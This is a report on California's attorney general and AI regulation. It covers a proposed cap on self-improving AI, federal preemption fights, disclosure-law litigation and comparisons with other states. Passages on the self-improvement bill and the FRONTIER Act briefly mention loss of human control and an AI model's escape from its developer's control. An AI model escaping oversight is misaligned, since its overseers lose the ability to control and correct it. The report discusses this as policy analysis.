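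Bonta sponsored the law on social media warnings and the increase in antitrust penalties, and he supported the children's chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. Those measures dealt with products and business conduct, whereas his current proposal would limit research inside a company.

Having an enforcer help write the rules can be useful. The office has just had trouble getting records from OpenAI, so it knows what evidence it lacks. A numerical limit would also give companies clearer notice than a ban on "unfair" practices. But an enforcer may prefer rules that make its own cases easier to win. The legislature and the governor can reject the bill, and Cal OES would adjust the limits, so Bonta would not control the rule alone.

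OpenAI might argue that the state would not need a new law if existing law already covered unsafe AI research. This argument would probably fail because the lawsuit is about security and misleading statements, while the bill is mostly about the pace of research. The California Supreme Court also said in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills are weak evidence of what the legislature intended.

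### Arguments for and against

Supporters argue that AI self-improvement leaves too little time to find problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who leads the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, said using AI to train AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. A lab might discover a fault in one model after using it to build the next. Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, warned runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. A limit on all labs could also help a lab that wants to slow down but fears losing ground to its rivals.

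No organised opposition had become public by 8 December, a day after the launch, but some objections are easy to foresee. The cap would not bind foreign labs or American ones outside the top five. Unless the leading labs are far enough ahead to slow down for a while without being overtaken, the cap could let companies that California supervises less closely take the lead.

A limit on computing power could also fail to slow self-improvement, because better methods let a lab make more progress with the same chips. A broad definition of self-improvement would restrict even the safety research that AI agents can do. The measurement problems seem to be the most serious weakness, since a lab could meet a badly defined cap by relabelling its work.

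The San Francisco Focal reports that Anthropic and other industry leaders have warned that self-improvement could lead to humans losing control of AI. This does not mean that they support a cap set by a state agency, and none of the leading labs is known to have taken a position on the bill. The industry may try to change the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies.

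### The two governors

Newsom has moved closer to this kind of regulation. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations for state safety standards covering all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap self-improvement. The proposed cap sounds closer to the conditional version of Becker's bill than to a standing limit. Newsom is not known to have commented on Becker's bill.

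Governor Newsom will almost certainly have left office before the bill reaches the governor's desk. His term ends on 4 January 2027, and California's constitution normally prevents either house from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which in this case is 7 January.

The decision would then fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Becerra called Newsom's recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly on legislation. He said, "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety." That clearly supports outside verification, but not necessarily a cap.

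### What happens next

The bill will start in the Senate's policy committees. If it would cost the state much money, it must also pass the appropriations committee in each house. SB 69 stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. To become law in 2027, the new bill has to pass both houses by September. It would then normally take effect on 1 January 2028, although the legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. If the bill stalls, legislators can take it up again in 2028.

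Becker's bill also has competition. The Information, in *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research*, expected it to be the main bill for slowing AI development, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on self-improving AI, which would amount to a cap of zero while it lasted. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, planned a similar ban with criminal penalties that would last until federal safeguards exist. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass such legislation.

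## Can the federal government override California?

Congress could override California's AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026, and President Donald Trump cannot do it alone. His administration has tried an executive order, a legislative proposal and a draft statement from a federal agency, but none has cancelled a California statute. The federal government is not known to have sued over a California AI law. The more immediate threat comes from xAI, which has asked a federal appeals court to block the state's training data law.

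### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so courts refuse to enforce state laws that conflict with it. Lawyers call this preemption. In express preemption, Congress passes a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, and courts decide how far the wording reaches. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, contains such a clause. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in Sacramento relied on Section 230 to strike down a California AI law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes.

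Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because a win for the injured driver would have removed that choice.

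Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states cannot regulate it at all, even with rules that match federal law. The Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) that the registration of foreign nationals is one such field. No federal statute regulates AI nearly as thoroughly, so field preemption is not yet a realistic threat to California.

In conflict and field preemption cases, courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, including consumer protection, unless it made that purpose clear.

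### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order directs federal officials. It does not change state law unless the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the memorandum could not override Texas's procedural rules.

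Trump's order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asks the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. Such a law would be unnecessary if the order could preempt those laws itself.

A federal agency is in a stronger position than the president because a binding agency rule can displace state law. But the agency must be using authority that Congress gave it, and the main dispute over both agencies the order enlisted has been whether they have that authority.

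### Rules that reach beyond California

The Constitution limits state AI laws even when Congress has not acted. Its commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefit. The order lists violating these limits as a possible ground for suing states. A developer usually releases one version of a model nationwide, so a California rule can change the model people use in Texas.

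A commerce clause challenge to SB 53 would probably fail, because the law applies equally to developers inside and outside the state and California has already won a similar argument. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms elsewhere, but the Supreme Court refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it had large effects in other states.

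Senator Becker's proposed cap on self-improving AI is more vulnerable. *Ross* was about goods sold in California, whereas the cap could govern research inside a data centre in another state. The bill's supporters would need to show that limiting that research protects Californians enough to justify the burden.

### Can California make companies disclose information?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak, and several of California's AI laws require companies to publish information. The outcome often depends on which test a judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, the state usually has to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Courts apply an even more lenient test to some purely factual disclosures.

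xAI sued Bonta over AB 2013, the training data law, in December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague and would take its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI had questioned whether the information was of any use to consumers. Bernal replied that someone might reasonably want to know if a model had trained on certain medical data.

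The California Department of Justice said it "celebrates this key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The win was fairly narrow, because Bernal held only that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law required too much.

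The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with the state and argued for relaxed review of laws that help accurate product information reach the public (Knight Institute, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

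At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is reasonable because the statute's list of 12 topics is not exhaustive. The court is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, but its choice of legal test would also affect the frameworks that companies must publish under SB 53.

Another Ninth Circuit ruling from November suggests that judges may allow some disclosure requirements while blocking others. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company's account of the catastrophic risks from its AI models is arguably more like a climate risk report than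 an emissions figure, because both kinds of risk report depend on judgments about the future.

The state's record on other speech claims is mixed. In August 2026, Judge Davila refused to stop Bonta from enforcing limits on children's personalised social media feeds against TikTok, Meta and Google (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). But the judge in *Kohls* struck down a second election deepfake law under the First Amendment.

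### Two attempts in Congress in 2025

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The ban also covered state rules on automated decision systems and would have set no federal safety standard in their place. Bonta opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Supporters tried again in November through the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. Bonta joined a bipartisan letter from 36 attorneys general opposing the proposal and wrote a separate letter, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Congress passed the defence act without the proposal.

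Attaching preemption to a must-pass bill was almost as controversial as the ban itself. The tactic gives opponents less time to object, but it also lets them remove the preemption without defeating a popular AI bill.

### The December order

Trump signed his order days after the defence bill negotiations failed to produce a ban. The order required the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force can argue that a law violates the commerce clause, is preempted by existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful, but a judge would still have to agree.

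The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some of the money left over from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws. The threat of losing money may be more effective than a lawsuit, because a state can lose it without any court ruling on its AI law. But the executive branch generally needs permission from Congress to add conditions to grants. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump on that point in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), which concerned cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers.

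The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It also exempts child safety from the law Trump's advisers were to draft. That exemption does not bind the task force, so it does not protect California's chatbot laws from a lawsuit.

Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. His remark appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the federal attempts up to 29 November. The review does not mention a published Commerce list or a cut to California's broadband money.

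### The two agencies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, began its own inquiry in September 2025, before Trump's order. It asked whether state limits on AI might be stopping companies from providing telecommunications services. A 1996 statute bars state rules that have that effect.

Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied on 18 December that the notice was too vague to support any action. They also argued that the FCC cannot preempt state AI laws because AI is an "information service", a category the agency has no authority to regulate. *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) supports their position. The Ninth Circuit let California enforce its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic because the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to block them.

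Trump's order also directed the FCC, after Commerce published its list, to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard would directly threaten SB 53 and AB 2013, but it would face the same objection about authority.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks after the order's deadline, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The FTC (2026) suggested that a company may deceive consumers if it secretly distorts its AI's answers for ideological reasons. A state law that forces a company to alter truthful answers could then conflict with federal law, and the FTC gave Colorado's act as its example.

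This theory has little bearing on most of what Bonta enforces. SB 53 and AB 2013 require companies to publish information, not to change a model's answers. A discrimination case over a hiring tool would come closer to the conduct the FTC described.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has left alone. EFF (2026) added that the draft policy statement would itself violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate. Lawyers at Steptoe were more cautious, writing in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the scope of this kind of preemption was unresolved. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would mainly inform courts of the FTC's view, because a policy statement is not a binding rule.

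### Colorado rewrites its law

Federal pressure contributed to a change in Colorado's AI law. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the state's AI act. On 14 May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

Colorado's leaders had been arguing about the act since 2024, so the lawsuits were not the only reason they weakened it. Still, a state can weaken a law to avoid the cost and risk of defending it. California may be less likely to do so because it has a larger legal staff and considerable experience with legal disputes against the federal government.

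Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that lawmakers in other states were returning with narrower bills on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and preventing AI catastrophes.

### Congress in 2026

On 20 March the White House published the legislative framework the order had called for, again asking for a single national standard with light regulation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft with a three-year preemption period, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models during that time. Trahan's office said it would displace AB 2013, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls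 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois among the laws this clause is aimed at. The clause does not seem to cover training data, so AB 2013 would probably survive.

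In return, the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, which under SB 53 go to Cal OES and may never reach Bonta. They could also enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost a company up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as a single violation. The federal definition of an incident appears to include a loss of control in which nobody is hurt, so it might cover an escape like OpenAI's in July.

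Whether the office would benefit from this exchange depends on the federal government. A new Commerce Department official would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could make them weak if the government wanted light regulation. California could not then set a higher standard in the same three areas. The bill might also block the monthly reports and independent checks in Becker's proposal, even if the cap on self-improvement survived.

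In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would require AI companies to take reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Ten days later, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). State enforcers evidently do not oppose federal AI rules as such.

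The November elections improved California's position. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal minimum would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. It could be hard to decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal law but defines incidents more narrowly.

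The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto the new version, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. A law that leaves California free to go further would therefore require a compromise.

### The case for one national rule

Companies that want preemption complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. A developer selling across the country may have to follow different definitions, deadlines and reporting rules in each state, which is hardest for a start-up with few lawyers. Trump's order also says that the United States is racing its adversaries and that complying with differing state laws slows it down.

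Another objection is that if California sets the strictest rule and companies apply it nationwide, voters in Ohio live under a law made by legislators they cannot vote out. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and conducts foreign policy, so it is the more natural authority on AI-assisted weapons or competition with China.

These are good arguments for a federal law on the most dangerous models. The complaint about start-ups is weaker against SB 53, whose penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident reporting rule, which would reduce duplication. The complaint applies better to the AI Transparency Act, because SB 1000, the amendment signed on 30 September 2026, removed the act's threshold of one million monthly users, so small developers now have to comply.

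Republicans disagree about preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called it a "non-starter", and the Washington Examiner noted that activists on both the left and the right want strong state rules.

### Bonta's answer

Bonta mainly argues that Congress may remove state protections without replacing them. In February he cited Congress's long gridlock over data protection, and the ten-year ban supports his concern. A national standard would address the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but a ban without one would leave companies with fewer rules and the public less protected.

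He also argues that states hear of harm first, because people complain to their attorney general, whose staff can spot a pattern and act faster than Congress. This argument is persuasive for deceptive advertising or chatbots that harm children. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risk, where the early evidence is usually inside a company or a federal agency, and consumer complaints did not reveal the July attack on Hugging Face, for example.

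Bonta also cites California's economy, the world's fourth largest, as proof that a state can protect residents and still encourage innovation. The economy does show that regulation and growth can coexist, but it offers little evidence about the impact of AI laws, most of which came into force in 2026.

Bonta supports some federal legislation but objects to federal rules that stop states from doing more. On 4 November 2026 he joined a bipartisan coalition of 45 attorneys general backing the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, S. 1748. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026) says this version "allows states to continue critical work to protect children".

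### Which of the office's tools are most exposed?

General consumer law is harder for the federal government to override than a statute written for AI. The ratings below are rough and reflect the federal proposals known by early December 2026.

| Tool | Risk from Congress or federal agencies | Risk from a First Amendment challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law | Low | Low for misleading statements about a product |
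| Public nuisance | Low now, higher if Congress sets testing standards | Low |
| Charity supervision | Low | Low |
| Laws on children's chatbots | Fairly low | High |
| AI Transparency Act | Moderate | Moderate |
| AB 2013 | Moderate | High until the Ninth Circuit rules |
| SB 53 | High | Moderate |

Much of the difference is political. Congress can preempt SB 53 by describing the few things it regulates. To displace the Unfair Competition Law, Congress would have to interfere with a statute that also covers car dealers and debt collectors, or explain why only AI companies should be exempt. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors avoided that dispute by preserving generally applicable laws, as well as laws protecting minors.

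Courts also have less reason to find that state consumer laws conflict with federal law. These laws have operated beside the Federal Trade Commission Act for decades, and both forbid deception, so a company can obey both. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so penalising a false safety claim is legally safer than ordering a company to publish a safety report.

Federal law can also limit enforcement under California's general laws. The "unlawful" prong of the Unfair Competition Law depends on other statutes, so if federal law displaced AB 2013, the office could not use that prong to enforce it.

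A general law can also conflict with a federal standard in a particular case, as the driver's claim did in *Geier*. The office's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the FRONTIER Act would probably not end it. But the office wants a court to order safer testing. If Congress had approved a certain way of testing models, or left the choice to developers, OpenAI could argue that the order would override Congress's decision. Penalties for misleading the public about OpenAI's monitoring would be much harder to challenge on those grounds.

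## Is the program the first of its kind?

The program is probably not the first of its kind, and no public evidence supports the claim. The phrase "first of its kind" comes from a news summary, not from Attorney General Bonta. New Jersey's attorney general launched a named AI initiative more than a year before Bonta's interview, and New York has since announced an AI unit and published far more about it than California has about its program. California's office is still unusual for the AI laws it enforces, the number of AI companies based in the state, and its role in OpenAI's restructuring.

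### Where the label comes from

NewsBytes, an Indian news site, called the program the first of its kind in its summary of a February 2026 Reuters interview. Reuters did not use that label, and came closest when it described California as embracing its role as an "AI watchdog". No known statement by Bonta supports the claim.

The office is not known to have called the program the country's first either. This is only weak evidence that it does not believe the program is the first. Attorneys general usually advertise their firsts, but this office has barely mentioned the program at all.

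Whether the program could be the first of its kind depends on what counts as the same kind. Dedicated AI teams are still rare in attorney general's offices. Such a team differs from a state AI agency elsewhere in government and from consumer or privacy lawyers who take AI cases as part of their ordinary work.

### Dedicated teams

New York has the best-documented team. Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on 17 November 2026, nine months after Bonta spoke to Reuters. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, from 1 January 2027. It will also propose policies and give technical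 help to investigators across the office.

In *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) places New York's AI enforcement unit inside the Economic Justice Division and says it will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. The unit's work will grow in June 2027, when more protections for children who use chatbots take effect, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

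New York has named a head, a parent division and the laws its unit will enforce, while California has published none of these for its program. Neither state has given a staff number, and James may have started the New York unit mostly with existing employees.

Like California's program, New York's unit, ASSET, has been called the first of its kind. *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force*, a web page from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a late November client alert that calls ASSET a "First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit". The firm may not have known about California's program, or may not have thought it qualified as an enforcement unit.

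New Jersey started earlier than both. In January 2025, then attorney general Matthew Platkin and the Division on Civil Rights, part of his department, launched a Civil Rights and Technology Initiative. They published guidance on how discrimination law applies to AI and planned a "Civil Rights Innovation Lab" to use technology in the division's own work. The initiative covered only discrimination and harassment, which is much narrower than "AI oversight, accountability and regulation", but it was a named AI effort in an attorney general's department before February 2026.

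Hiring technical experts was not new either, since Colorado's attorney general had advertised for a technologist in March 2025.

California may have been the first state with a general AI team in its attorney general's office if Bonta already had a working team in February 2026, but nobody outside the office can confirm that he did.

### AI agencies outside the attorney general's office

Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in its Department of Commerce in 2024. The office studies AI, advises the legislature, and can agree to relax some rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. Because it exists partly to help companies, it is a poor comparison for a program that is supposed to hold them to account.

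New York has a stronger agency, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul named him deputy director on 21 September 2026, weeks before developers had to begin registering with the office.

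DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the powers that the amended RAISE Act gives the department. Several go further than anything in SB 53:

- The department can write whatever rules it needs to carry out the act. SB 53 gives no California agency such a broad power.
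- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
- Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the office's running costs.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, while SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation.

The two laws are otherwise similar because New York rewrote its act to match SB 53. They use the same computing threshold, almost the same revenue threshold, and very similar definitions of a critical safety incident. New York's law therefore shares SB 53's weakness on escapes in which nobody is hurt.

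Most other states have an official in charge of AI, but that person usually manages the government's own use of AI rather than investigating companies. StateScoop cites a November 2026 survey by a national association of state technology chiefs, which found that at least 46 states had an official responsible for directing AI initiatives. Even for that work, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge.

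### AI cases without an AI team

Texas shows how much an attorney general can do about AI with privacy and consumer staff. In June 2024, 20 months before Bonta named his program, Attorney General Ken Paxton created a team to enforce the state's privacy laws. The team focused on privacy rather than AI, but in a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune (2024), Paxton included companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" among the risks to Texans.

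Within months, in September 2024, Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. He had investigated whether the company overstated the product's accuracy, and his office called that investigation "first-of-its-kind" as well. In August 2025 his office began investigating two AI developers whose chatbots allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals. The law firm Hudson Cook notes that Paxton used civil investigative demands, which work much like California's investigative subpoenas, and relied on ordinary consumer protection law.

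Texas also gets information directly from the public. The Texas Attorney General's Office opened a website for privacy complaints in July 2024 and received more than 2,000 in about a year. The state's AI law, Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a similar website for complaints about AI systems and gives the attorney general sole power to enforce it, according to Tech Policy Press. The office can demand information about how a system works after a single complaint. The law is weaker in other ways. Many of its bans cover only intentional misuse, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

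Connecticut is an obvious comparison because its attorney general, William Tong, sat beside Bonta in the Reuters interview. Eight days later, Tong published a memorandum on how existing laws apply to AI, citing the sexual images made with Grok as an example of harm from AI (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bonta had published similar advice 13 months earlier.

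Tong then helped write a broad AI law with Governor Ned Lamont and a state senator, according to the Connecticut Governor's Office (*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The law has 39 sections, on subjects including companion chatbots, hiring tools, AI-related layoffs and whistleblowers at frontier AI companies (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). They take effect in stages from October 2026 to January 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce most of them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Tong has no known AI team to do this work, so Connecticut may soon face the shortage of expertise that Bonta's program is supposed to fix.

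Florida has no known AI team either, but it was the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, more than five months before California sued. The Florida Attorney General's Office calls the lawsuit the first by a state in the title of *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) also reports that it appears to be the first of its kind.

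Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings and sold ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers. The claims are product liability, negligence, and unfair and deceptive trade practices, none of which requires an AI statute. The state wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Florida prosecutors are also criminally investigating whether OpenAI bears any responsibility for an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. They opened the investigation after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility and says it is cooperating.

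Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, but other states had already sued over other companies' chatbots. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, and Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026. After the eight-state action in October, California was at least the tenth state to sue OpenAI. The earlier cases against OpenAI mainly concern ChatGPT's responses to users, not how OpenAI tests its models.

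### Joint task forces

Attorneys general have also tried to build expertise together. In November 2025 Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, became chairs of an AI task force organised by the Attorney General Alliance, an association of state attorneys general. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* lists the task force's jobs as keeping attorneys general informed about AI, developing basic safeguards for the industry, and providing a permanent forum for discussion.

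The task force can't sue anyone, and it includes companies. The Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* describes it as a "multi-sector effort", and the Utah Attorney General's Office quotes a Microsoft executive praising the two chairs. OpenAI also joined as a partner. A year later at least ten states were suing OpenAI, though neither North Carolina nor Utah was among them. Companies know things about AI that state lawyers need to learn, but a company that helps develop safeguards has an interest in making them easy to meet. A state that relied on the task force for technical knowledge would have trouble investigating one of the partners. Bonta is not known to have joined the task force.

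Coalitions formed for a particular case have produced more visible results. The law firm Benesch points out that these coalitions let attorneys general share information and coordinate investigations, as they have long done after data breaches. The California Attorney General's Office joined one such coalition, of 42 attorneys general, to oppose the Character.AI sale. California and Connecticut are also founding members of a group of privacy regulators, formed in April 2025, that shares expertise and coordinates investigations. Borrowing another state's experts may make more sense for a small state than hiring its own.

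### The states compared

| State | AI staff in the attorney general's office | Main AI law | AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Program named February 2026; no known head or team | SB 53, in force January 2026, and several others | xAI investigation, January 2026; OpenAI lawsuit, November 2026 |
| New York | ASSET unit, announced November 2026, with a named head | RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | None known from the new unit |
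| Texas | Privacy team, created June 2024, that also covers AI | Chapter 552, in force January 2026 | Pieces settlement, September 2024; investigation of two chatbot developers, August 2025 |
| Connecticut | No dedicated team known | Public Act 26-15, in stages from October 2026 | No lawsuit against an AI developer known |
| Utah | No dedicated team known; separate AI policy office since 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force May 2024 | Snap lawsuit, June 2025 |
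| Florida | No dedicated team known | None needed for its lawsuit | OpenAI lawsuit, June 2026 |

The table shows no clear link between having an AI team and bringing AI cases. Florida and Utah sued without such a team. A team may still be useful, because proving a case takes much more technical knowledge than filing it, and most of these cases are at an early stage.

### California's other AI regulators

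Within California, the attorney general's office shares AI work with at least three other bodies.

The governor's January 2026 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to handle reports under SB 53, compared with eight positions for the attorney general's office under the same law. According to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5, the money would pay for one channel for developers and the public to report incidents and another for developers to submit confidential summaries of catastrophic risk. The legislature's cost estimates had left out Cal OES because of late changes to SB 53.

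Two people can set up a reporting system and forward the reports, but they would struggle to judge whether a developer's explanation of an incident is technically sound. Cal OES has some related work to draw on. An existing law requires it to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure such as power and water, according to the LegiScan text of SB 69. The same budget proposed two more positions for a state playbook on AI and cybersecurity. But most of the agency's 1,914 proposed positions are for disasters, emergency calls and grants.

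The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, makes the state's rules on automated decisions. It completed the rules in September 2025. They apply when a business covered by the state's privacy act uses personal information and software to fully or largely replace human judgment in an important decision, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The business must tell people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a human. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

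The Civil Rights Department enforces the state's laws against discrimination in work and housing. Its rules on automated hiring and employment systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They make clear that an employer can be liable for discrimination caused by software used on its behalf, and require employers to keep the system's data for four years. Evidence that an employer tested the software for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case.

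| Body | Rules it makes | Information it receives | How it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's office | Few of its own | SB 53 whistleblower reports; some reports under the AI Transparency Act | Sues in court |
| Cal OES | No general power to write AI safety rules | SB 53 incident reports and risk summaries | Leaves SB 53 lawsuits to the attorney general |
| Privacy agency | Automated decisions that use personal information | Consumers' complaints; risk assessment filings from 2028 | Imposes fines after an administrative hearing |
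| Civil Rights Department | Automated systems in employment | Complaints from workers, tenants and others | Investigates, tries to settle, then can sue |

These powers overlap most when software makes decisions about people. Suppose a large employer uses AI to reject job applicants automatically, and the software turns down older people more often. The Civil Rights Department could pursue the employer for age discrimination, and the privacy agency could fine it for not telling applicants about the software. The attorney general could sue over either problem. He could also sue the software's maker if it had advertised the product as unbiased.

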